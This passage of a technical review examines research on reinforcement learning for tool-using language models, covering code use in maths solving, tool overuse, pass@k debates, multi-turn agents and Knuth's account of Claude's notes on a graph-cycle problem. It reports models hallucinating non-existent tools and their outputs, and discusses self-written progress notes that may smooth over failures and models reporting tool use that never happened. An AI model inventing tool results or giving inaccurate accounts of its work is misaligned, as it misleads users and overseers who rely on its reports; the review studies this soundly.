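Feng and colleagues saved versions of ReTool throughout the reinforcement learning and examined their answers to the AIME problems. The starting point was the model after its supervised stage, so these changes happened during reinforcement learning:

- The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to about 6,000. It fell steeply at first and later grew a little. Feng and colleagues think that short programs replaced long hand calculations, and that the programs then became more complex.
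- The share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%, and the code became almost five times as long.
- Code began earlier in the response. This change was small, since the averages all lie between about 52% and 62% of the way through.

Cheng and colleagues also found that solutions with Python were shorter than solutions in words alone. But they can't attribute this to reinforcement learning, because they had already excluded every teacher example longer than 16,000 tokens from the supervised stage.

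Feng and colleagues also describe how ReTool repairs failed code. In one rollout, the model wrote a program that called greedy(), a function the program didn't define. After the interpreter returned an error, the model wrote "Oops", noted that the functions had to be in the same scope, and produced a version that ran. Feng and colleagues call this behaviour emergent because the supervised examples didn't explicitly teach it.

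To measure how common such repairs were, they counted words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. The count peaked early in training and then fell. They attribute the fall to the model writing correct code on the first attempt more often, but the count would also fall if the model kept repairing its code without using those words. The count also can't show where the habit came from, because the supervised examples were derived from long written solutions that may have contained similar corrections in words.

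### Three ways of using code

Longer programs could mean only that the model does more arithmetic in Python. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, looked at what the code was for. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and, besides a proof that tools widen the range of solutions a model can produce, they describe three patterns in its work:

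- **Insight-to-computation transformation:** the model reasons in words until it has turned an abstract problem into one that an algorithm can solve, then writes the algorithm.
- **Exploration and verification via code:** the model doesn't yet know how to solve the problem, so it tests guesses with short programs.
- **Offloading complex calculation:** the model knows each step and uses Python to avoid slips in tedious algebra or arithmetic.

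Their example of the insight-to-computation pattern is a problem about polygons. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? The model turned the geometry into the equation

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π,

where x = a/(a + b). The equation holds when the sides together go exactly once around the circle. The model then remarked that the equation might have no exact solution by formula, but that a program could check each pair numerically. If the left side minus π is positive at one value of x and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. So the program tested all 10,000 pairs for a change of sign, once between 0 and 0.5 and once between 0.5 and 1, leaving out x = 0.5 because a and b would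 then be equal. It printed 940, which the model gave as its answer.

The answer is correct, and the code does what the model wrote it would do. However, the program would miss two zero crossings within the same interval, because the curve has the same sign at both ends. No such case changes the count here, but nothing in the printed transcript rules it out.

The example of exploration is harder to interpret. The model finds a candidate answer, √3, by hand, runs three short programs on other cases, and then derives √3 with algebra. Lin and Xu write that the programs confirmed the guess and led the model towards a proof. The printed numbers are consistent with √3. But the model wrote that one of the cases was "not helpful" and, after another, that it "doesn't seem to help", before trying a different approach. We can't tell from the transcript whether the programs contributed to the derivation.

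Two other teams used language models to label the purpose of the code. Cheng and colleagues found that their 30B model used code more often to explore, by working out small cases or searching through many configurations, than to do exact arithmetic. Feng and colleagues found that the code in ReTool was mostly for calculation and verification, and that its purposes became more varied after reinforcement learning. The two studies used different labels and problems, so their results don't conflict, but neither shows how often the three patterns occur in general.

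Lin and Xu found the patterns by reading the trained model's solutions, and they call them emergent. To show that reinforcement learning produced the patterns, someone would have to count them in solutions the original model writes when it has access to Python.

They did run a controlled experiment on when the model calls its tool. They first added a bonus for early code to the reward, and training collapsed. Like the format score in Ye and colleagues' method, the bonus took over whenever every answer in a group was correct, and about half of those answers received a negative advantage merely for calling Python later than average. Lin and Xu therefore left the reward alone and changed the advantage of each correct rollout that contained code:

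A_i = Â_i + clip(δ · (p_i − mean(p)) / mean(L), −k Â_i, k Â_i).

Here Â_i is the usual advantage for correctness, p_i is the position of the first piece of code, and mean(L) is the average length of the correct responses that contain code. Because δ is negative, early code raises the advantage. The advantage of a correct answer stays positive because k, which is 0.7 or 0.9, is below 1.

This moved the model's first call on AIME 2025 from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000 and raised the average number of calls from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median rose from 2 calls to 13. Accuracy stayed the same. So ReTool's earlier calls may not be a cause of its higher scores, and a model that uses its tools earlier and more often isn't necessarily better at solving problems.

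### Calls that the model does not need

Frequent tool calls can even do harm. Zeng, You and colleagues (*The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, 2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. They classed a problem as simple for a model if it got the problem right at least half the time. They then gave the model tools and let it decide whether to use them.

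ReTool's 32B model averaged 3.09 tool calls on simple problems, and its accuracy fell from 98.1% without tools to 91.8% with them. The Qwen model that Feng and colleagues started from averaged 1.47 calls, and its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.1%. On complex problems, ReTool's model did no better with tools than without them. It averaged slightly fewer calls on these problems (2.90) than on simple ones, so it was not calling tools in response to difficulty.

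The size of the drop is uncertain. The attempts without tools both sort the problems and serve as the baseline, so a model that was lucky on a problem will tend to do worse on it the next time, with or without a tool. Feng and colleagues also report 95.9% for ReTool on GSM8K as a whole, which suggests the test conditions matter. Not every trained model gets worse, since a 7B model trained with SimpleTIR, which filters out problematic rollouts, improved from 89.9% to 96.9% on simple problems when it had the tool.

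Comparing ReTool with the original Qwen model can't establish that reinforcement learning caused the extra calls, because ReTool's supervised examples also contained code. Cheng and colleagues found that calls became much more frequent early in supervised training, while accuracy fell. Many of those calls repeated checks or formed loops. The researchers describe this pattern as learning the form of tool use before its substance.

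Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence of how the reward affects tool use. When they rewarded only the outcome, the number of tool calls kept rising during training, eventually by 65%. When they rewarded both correctness and efficient tool use, calls fell by 66.7% in a 7B model and by 60.7% in a 32B model, with no loss of accuracy. This is to be expected, because an outcome reward does not penalize a call that leaves the answer correct.

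They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred responses were correct answers with few tool calls, and the rejected ones were correct answers with many. In a 32B model, this cut tool use by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%. Unnecessary calls therefore seem fairly easy to remove, at least in mathematics, where the model can often do the work itself.

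### Calls to tools that do not exist

When the right tool isn't available, a model should say so. Tool hallucination means calling a tool that doesn't exist or using one that doesn't fit the task. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes tool hallucination more common.

The researchers chose 296 tools from an existing safety test and wrote two requests for each, such as a question about the current time in a particular village. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could answer even partly from memory. One version of the test gives the model no tools, and the other gives it only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model can't complete any of the requests, so it should decline. Another language model judges whether it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one, and the hallucination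 rate is the share of responses in which it did.

Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require tools. One had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly. They kept the data, reward and training settings the same to separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Hallucination rate, no tool | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
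|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model that reasoned first became much better at real tool tasks, but it almost always hallucinated when it should have declined. It still followed instructions nearly as well as before, and its score on IFEval, a standard test of this, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%. Its score on a separate test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

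Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is most closely associated with the reasoning step. The experiment supports this, but the model that reasoned first also learned far more from its training, as measured by reward, and the additional learning may also have increased hallucination. Comparing the two models at the same reward would help separate the effects of learning and reasoning.

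The effect also appeared without tool training. Yin and colleagues trained the same original model only on GSM8K, and both hallucination rates again rose as the model got better at mathematics. They compared the model's activations before and after this training, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. Training on mathematics had therefore changed how the model processed tool requests, although this doesn't show that the change caused the hallucinations.

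Newer models hallucinated less, and reasoning made a smaller difference. Users can switch Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on and off without changing the weights. With no tool available, the model hallucinated in 4.1% of cases with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four responses out of 296. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. For Qwen3-32B, turning reasoning on raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all four comparisons, but the much larger increase in the Qwen2.5 experiment may not be typical.

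Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained to reason first. One, an instruction not to use any tools that the prompt didn't provide, hardly helped. The hallucination rate with no tool fell from 90.2% to 87.5%, and the rate with an irrelevant tool fell from 100.0% to 98.9%.

Yin and colleagues also used DPO to train the model to say that the right tool was missing instead of inventing the tool and its output. To keep the model from learning to decline everything, they included examples where the right tool was available, the preferred response used it, and the rejected response refused. This reduced the rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, still above those of the original model. The reward on real tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, losing almost half of the gain from training. Yin and colleagues see this as a trade-off between reliability and ability under current methods. But they tested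 only two remedies on one 7B model, and did not try changing the reward during reinforcement learning, which is how Zeng and colleagues reduced unnecessary calls without losing accuracy.

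## Does the training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

If a model solves 30% of problems before training and 60% afterwards, it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It may also have become more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish between these changes, so researchers give both versions many attempts at each problem and compare which problems each solves at least once.

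The answer depends on the task. When a model solves mathematics or programming problems in a single piece of text, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make it more reliable. Giving it a tool lets it find solutions it otherwise couldn't, with or without training. On tasks that need a long chain of actions, evidence from 2026 suggests that training also lets models succeed where the untrained model fails in over a hundred attempts.

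### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample of n attempts, of which c succeeded. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual unbiased estimate is

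1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. For example, suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler formula would give 0.67.

Averaging over problems can reverse how two models rank. Suppose a test has two problems. The untrained model solves each with probability 0.05, while the trained model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

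| Attempts | Untrained model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| k = 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| k = 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The untrained model overtakes the trained one at k = 14. Training made this model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it no longer solves a problem that it could occasionally solve before.

### The case that training only concentrates what is there

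Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models that solved problems without tools. They took base models (models before reinforcement learning) from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with versions trained on outcome rewards. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with pictures.

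In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. They conclude that training shifts probability towards solutions the base model already produces, and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is for a model. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues collected 16 solutions from each model and calculated the base model's perplexity on them. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the most likely of the base model's own solutions. This fits their explanation, but two problems are a very small sample.

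A simpler explanation is that training makes a model's output less varied, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The choice of training algorithm also made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including PPO and GRPO, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

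Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. A 7B model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* that supervised training also raised pass@k on 60 AIME problems, with up to 640 attempts each, and that further reinforcement learning didn't raise it again. This suggests that when a system goes through both stages, as ReTool did, some of its new abilities may come from the supervised examples.

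However, Deng and colleagues also found that each stage of training made some problems solvable and others unsolvable. This contradicts the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' claim, which implies that a trained model can solve only problems the earlier model could already solve.

### Longer training and composed skills

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two main replies. The first is that training has to go on for longer. *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. But in Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell as training went on, so continuing the same procedure may not be enough.

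The other reply is that models gain new skills by combining old ones, as *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues. For example, suppose a task has ten steps and the base model has a 0.3 chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the chance for each step to 0.9, the model completes the task in about 35% of attempts.

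The base model could already do each step in this example, so training only made the steps more reliable. But the complete solution is effectively new. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count abilities by the step or by the task, and this choice matters more when a task has more steps.

### Lin and Xu's proof

Lin and Xu argue that tools overcome the limit that Yue and colleagues describe. Their proof concerns a model's support, which is the set of all rollouts y that it can produce for a problem x:

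supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }.

They start from a theorem by Wu and colleagues, which states that reinforcement learning on outcome rewards can't add anything to the support of a text-only model, because it can't reinforce a solution that never appears in a rollout. Language models normally give every token some tiny probability, however, so the support in this sense includes almost any text. Lin and Xu therefore count only rollouts with a probability of at least some threshold ε:

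supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }.

Their theorem is that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the text-only model's thresholded support is strictly smaller than that of the same model with a tool and lies entirely within it. The proof goes as follows:

1. The model with the tool can write any text-only solution by never calling the tool.
2. Consider a problem whose solution requires the value H(x), where H is a random oracle. This is an idealized black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string again if the input is repeated.
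3. With the tool, the model gets the string by making one call. Without it, the model has to guess, and is right with a chance of 2^(−m).
4. If y* is a rollout that contains the correct string, then q_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) · 2^(−m).
5. For a large enough m, we can choose ε between these two probabilities. The rollout is then in the thresholded support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model.

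If m is 20 and the model with the tool produces y* half the time, the text-only model produces it about once in two million attempts.

The first step of the proof covers the plain support but not the thresholded one. Suppose ε is 0.008 and the text-only model writes a certain solution with probability 0.010. If the model with the tool starts half its rollouts with a tool call, the probability of that solution may drop to 0.005, below the threshold. So the proof shows that a tool can add solutions, but not that it never removes any. This matters in practice because some untrained models get worse when given Python, as Cheng and colleagues found.

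The third step assumes that the tool is the only way to obtain H(x). That is true of a random oracle, but Python runs ordinary algorithms, which a model could in principle work through in writing. Lin and Xu address this with a second argument, about length. They group rollouts that use the same core algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one rollout that uses it and fits within B, counting the prompt and all tool calls and results. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python. Writing out each check in words would take at least ten million tokens, and Lin and Xu's experiments allowed 16,384. For any fixed budget, some problems are therefore large enough that only the program fits.

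This argument is about strategies, and a text-only model may reach the same answer with a different one. For example, it can find the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 by adding the sums for 3 and for 5 and subtracting the sum for 15, which takes hardly more text for a limit of a billion than for a limit of 1,000. So the tool is necessary only when no such shortcut exists or the model can't find one. The argument also ignores a program's running time, and requires only that the model has some chance, however small, of writing the right program.

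### Separating the tool from the training

Lin and Xu also measured pass@k with Qwen3-8B. They built Omni-MATH-512 from a larger set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems by selecting the 512 hardest that software can grade. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | k = 1, with Python | k = 1, text only | k = 256, with Python | k = 256, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
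| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The model with Python was ahead of the text-only model at every k. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, and the gaps at k = 256 are just two and three problems, so Omni-MATH-512 provides better evidence. On 15.4% of its problems, the model with Python succeeded at least once in 256 attempts and the text-only model never did. The reverse was true of 1.8%. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well each problem suited an algorithmic solution. Even on the least suitable problems, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead.

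But in this comparison, Lin and Xu describe the model with Python as trained by reinforcement learning and the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B. The comparison therefore seems to combine the effect of the tool with the effect of training.

Deng and colleagues separate the two. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and 2025:

- the base model, reasoning in text
- the base model, prompted to use Python
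- a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in text
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to use Python

The first two versions differ only in how they work on the problem, so comparing them shows what the tool adds. Comparing the second with the fourth shows what training adds when both have the tool. Deng and colleagues found that Python raised pass@k compared with reasoning in text, but as k grew, the base models matched or overtook the trained ones. So in this experiment, the tool made more problems solvable, while training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. This suggests that much of the gap Lin and Xu found at k = 256 comes from Python itself, although they used a different model.

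The result may not hold for every base model. Deng and colleagues' model could use Python when prompted, but Cheng and colleagues' 30B model almost never called its tool before training. A model can't benefit from a tool it never calls, so in that case training may add the ability to find solutions that depend on the tool.

### Tests on agents that take many turns

Many of these mathematics problems need few or no tool calls, but an agent's task may require dozens of actions, each depending on earlier results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends pass@k to pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. For example, to answer a question about the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to find out who the director is before it can search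 for the nationality. With T = 1, it can make only one of these searches per attempt, so it has to know or guess the rest, however many attempts it gets.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 HotpotQA questions, once with GRPO and once by imitating worked examples. They tested the models on 100 comparison questions, 100 bridge questions and 100 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. Comparison questions need two independent searches. In bridge questions, such as the one about the director, the second search depends on the first. The models could search up to five times per attempt on both kinds of question, but had no tool for the mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

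| Problems | Base, k = 1 | Reinforcement learning, k = 1 | Base, k = 64 | Reinforcement learning, k = 64 | Imitation, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.5 | 43.3 | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Comparison | 18.6 | 27.8 | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Bridge | 36.3 | 33.5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On bridge questions, the result was the opposite of Yue and colleagues'. The base model was slightly better at k = 1, but the trained model overtook it at around k = 4. By k = 64, the trained model had solved five questions the base model had not, and missed one the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's abilities.

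The evidence for this is weak. If training had no effect and each of these six differences were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, since its true chance of success could still be as high as 4 or 5%. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. No experiment of this kind can establish that the base model would never succeed.

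The trained model's attempts were also somewhat more varied, with an average of 45.5 different search sequences per bridge question, compared with 40.1 for the base model. More variety tends to help at large k and can hurt at k = 1, so the added variety could explain the pattern without any new ability. Testing the base model at higher temperatures would help settle the question, but Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature.

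The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearer. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. The imitation model also used far fewer different sequences of searches, 14.7 per question. Imitation narrowed what the model could do here, but widened it in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. The worked examples may explain this, because Zhai and colleagues built theirs from a fixed template, while Yue and colleagues' model learned from a strong model's full reasoning.

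Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training can extend what an agent completes. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks, and the trained models stayed ahead of their base models up to k = 128. The same was true when they used PPO and GiGPO instead of GRPO.

However, the advantage depended on how many turns the agents had. The next table shows the 4B model's pass@8, in percent, before and after GRPO training.

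| Task | Full limit | Base, quarter of the limit | Trained, quarter of the limit | Base, full limit | Trained, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (navigating a grid) | 70 turns | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming with test results) | 10 turns | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 24 turns | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (querying databases) | 10 turns | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

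With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did no better than the base model on any task. A short limit makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but this can't explain the programming result, because an agent can submit a complete program on its first turn.

To find out why the trained model needed more turns, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of situations in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake. When the researchers introduced a mistake just before the models took over, the trained model's action was better in 67.3% of situations in programming and 65.7% in FrozenLake. It also completed 38.5% of these programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. So the training mainly improved the model's ability to recover from errors and keep going,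 which requires enough turns to make a mistake and fix it.

The base model could already recover from errors sometimes, so training made an existing ability more reliable. In a long task with several errors, that greater reliability can make the difference in whether the agent ever succeeds, as in the ten-step example.

Zhu and colleagues found further support for this on a set of command-line tasks. The base model assigned similar probabilities to the trained model's individual actions and to its own. But the trained model's complete successful rollouts were vastly more probable under that model than under the base model. The second measure is less informative because it includes the reasoning text and depends on the exact wording, and the base model might reach the same result in other words.

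Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model weaker under short turn limits. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training, the 4B model's programming score with a quarter of the full turn limit rose to 38.1%, above the base model's 34.0%. Its score with the full limit did not fall.

### When answers can be guessed

Pass@k counts an attempt as successful if the final answer is right, whatever the reasoning, so a large k gives a model many chances to guess. On a question with two possible answers, five random guesses will include the right one 97% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 23% of the time in 256 attempts and about 64% of the time in 1,024. A model can do better than this by guessing only plausible answers.

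Zhai and colleagues also tested their models with no searches allowed. The imitation model answered 27% of the comparison questions correctly at k = 1 and 67% at k = 64, so it must have remembered or guessed the answers. On bridge questions, which have many more possible answers, it reached only 20% at k = 64. High scores on comparison questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can find and combine information.

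However, guessing is unlikely to explain Yue and colleagues' overall result. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guessed program would hardly ever pass all the tests. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 out of 25. On the harder AIME 2024, it was five out of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four out of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but they suggest that the models really could solve most of the problems counted as solvable.

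Once guessing has been ruled out, success at high k shows that the model can produce a solution at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning correct attempts to reinforce. It doesn't show understanding in the sense used here, since the model may not be able to state the method or apply it to a changed problem. It is also useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt, such as a programmer who can run 100 attempts against a good set of tests and keep the one that passes.

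## What does a model's own log of solving an open problem show?

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved part of an open mathematical problem by writing and running Python programs, and kept notes on its progress in a file. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) recounts the session, quotes from the notes and proves that the solution works. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had spent several weeks on the problem while writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, and his friend Filip Stappers gave it to the model. Neither of them knew a general solution, so the model is unlikely to have recalled one from its training data, unlike the sum 233,168, which it could have recalled.

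### The problem

The problem starts with m³ points, called vertices, one for each triple of whole numbers i, j and k from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arcs lead out of each vertex, each adding 1 to a different number in the triple, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The task is to divide all the arcs among three Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every vertex exactly once before returning to the start.

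For m = 3, the graph has 27 vertices and 81 arcs. From vertex 012, for example, arcs lead to 112, 022 and 010, and each of the three cycles must take a different one. There are therefore six ways to assign the arcs at each vertex and 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, for the whole graph. Nearly all of them fail. The simplest fails, in which one cycle always raises i, another j and the third k, because the route that raises i goes from 000 to 100 to 200 and then returns to 000, missing the other 24 vertices.

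Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16. They were looking for a rule that works for every m above 2. No solution exists for m = 2.

### Thirty-one explorations

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to update a file called plan.md after every program it ran, before doing anything else. The notes number the model's attempts, or explorations, from 1 to 31.

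In the first exploration, Claude restated the task as choosing, for each vertex, one of the six ways to assign its arcs to the cycles. It tested some simple formulas for this choice, and none worked. It then tried a brute-force search for m = 3, which was too slow. In explorations 3 to 5, Claude used snake-like paths that sweep through the graph row by row. One of these paths was a Hamiltonian cycle, but Claude could not split the remaining arcs into two more.

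In exploration 15, the model took a more useful approach, grouping the vertices into layers by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arc adds 1 to the sum, so it leads from one layer to the next. A route that starts in layer 0 therefore returns there every m steps. If it visits all m² vertices of that layer before repeating one, it visits the whole graph.

Claude first tried a rule that depended only on s, and noted that it didn't work. No such rule can work, because the changes to i and j would be the same on every trip through the layers. The route would return to its start after at most m trips, having visited at most m of the m² vertices in layer 0.

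The next explorations mostly combined the layers with computer search. Exploration 18 found a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Exploration 20 found one for m = 4 using simulated annealing, a random search that makes small changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Later runs solved m = 6 and m = 8, but Claude found no pattern that covered all sizes. After exploration 25, Claude wrote that simulated annealing "cannot give a general construction" and that it needed "pure math".

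Exploration 27 came close to a solution. Claude took the snake-like cycle from exploration 4 and made two more cycles by rotating the roles of i, j and k. The original cycle raises i on every layer except the last, where it raises k if i is 0 and j otherwise. The three cycles therefore conflict only at vertices in the last layer that have a 0 among their coordinates. There are 3(m − 1) such vertices, or 6 of the 27 vertices for m = 3 and 24 of the 729 for m = 9. At vertex 011, for instance, two cycles raise k and none raises j. Claude could not repair the conflicts, and exploration 29 ruled out this approach.

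In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20. It noted that the choice in layer 0 depended only on j, and the choice in layers 1 and 2 only on i. In exploration 31, about an hour after the session began, Claude turned this into a Python program for general m. The table gives Knuth's simplified version of the rule.

| Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 raises | Cycle 1 raises | Cycle 2 raises |
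|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | any other i | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |

### Does the rule work?

Claude tested its program for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then tested every odd m from 3 to 101, and each time the program produced three complete cycles. Knuth proved that it does so for every odd m.

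His proof for cycle 0 starts from the fact that this cycle raises i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. For each value of i, just one vertex meets both conditions. The cycle must therefore visit all m² vertices with that i in one stretch before it leaves. For m = 3, the stretch with i = 0 is

022, 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020, 021.

The vertices of layer 0 in this stretch are 000, 012 and 021. Their last coordinates are 0, 2 and 1, so k rises by 2 on each trip through the layers, counting 0 as following 2. Steps of 2 reach every value of k before returning to the first when m is odd, but only half of them when m is even. With m = 4, a cycle following the same rule leaves i = 0 after 8 of the 16 vertices there and never visits the other 8. Knuth gives similar arguments for the other values of i and the other two cycles. By 4 March, Kim Morrison had formalised Knuth's proof in Lean, a language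 in which software checks each step of a proof.

Knuth also counted the rules of this kind, in which the choice depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m − 1 or in between. For m = 3, these three cases are the numbers 0, 2 and 1, so any solution for m = 3 can be extended to a rule for larger m. Of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3, 760 give rules that work for every odd m.

By these counts, a solver who stretched a random solution for m = 3 in this way, without knowing why it should work, would succeed about one time in six. Claude's starting point wasn't random, and it may have been the solution for m = 4. Even so, Claude's success on this last step is only moderate evidence that it knew why the rule would generalise.

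Of the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3, 1,012 generalise to m = 5. Sixteen of those fail at m = 7, and the remaining 996 work for every odd m. So Claude's five tests were enough for a rule of this form, but Knuth had to analyse the whole class of rules to know that.

### Checking the notes

The file plan.md is the model's own summary, not a log from the harness. Readers can still use arithmetic or later work to check several of the entries Knuth quotes or describes.

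| Exploration | What the notes state | What can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A formula for a snake-like cycle | The cycle is a classical one, but Knuth found a misprint in the formula |
| 15 | Every arc leads from one layer to the next | True, since every arc adds 1 to the sum |
| 18 | A solution for m = 3 in 0.1 seconds, after 10,932 search steps | Solutions exist, but confirming the time and the count would take the original run |
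| 24 | Solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 | Stappers had already found solutions for these sizes |
| 27 | Three Hamiltonian cycles with 3(m − 1) conflicts | Correct for every m, by the argument above |
| 31 | Three complete cycles for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 | Confirmed by Stappers's tests and Knuth's proof |

The misprint is the only error in this list, which suggests the notes are accurate. However, Knuth describes only about half of the explorations individually, and he chose what to quote. He also hasn't formally published his note, which he calls an "unpublication" in *Recent News* (2026), a page on his website. The entries about failed runs matter most for a study of self-reports, and they are the hardest for outsiders to check. A later section covers cases where models report tool use that never happened.

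How the notes were written also limits what they can show. Stappers wanted an entry after every run, but he had to remind Claude every two or three programs to document its progress. Claude may therefore have written some entries after the next run, when it already had later results in its context. Random errors forced Stappers to restart the session several times, and each restart lost some earlier search results, so the work was less continuous than the numbered list suggests.

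An interactive web page, also called *Claude's Cycles*, makes the search look even smoother by dividing the 31 explorations into four stages of steadily growing insight. It dates the discovery that the layers matter to explorations 1 to 8, although Knuth reports that the layers first appeared in exploration 15. It also credits Knuth with testing the program up to m = 99, although Stappers had tested it up to m = 101. People who know how a search ended easily turn it into a tidy story, and a model summarising its own finished work could do the same.

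### The even case since then

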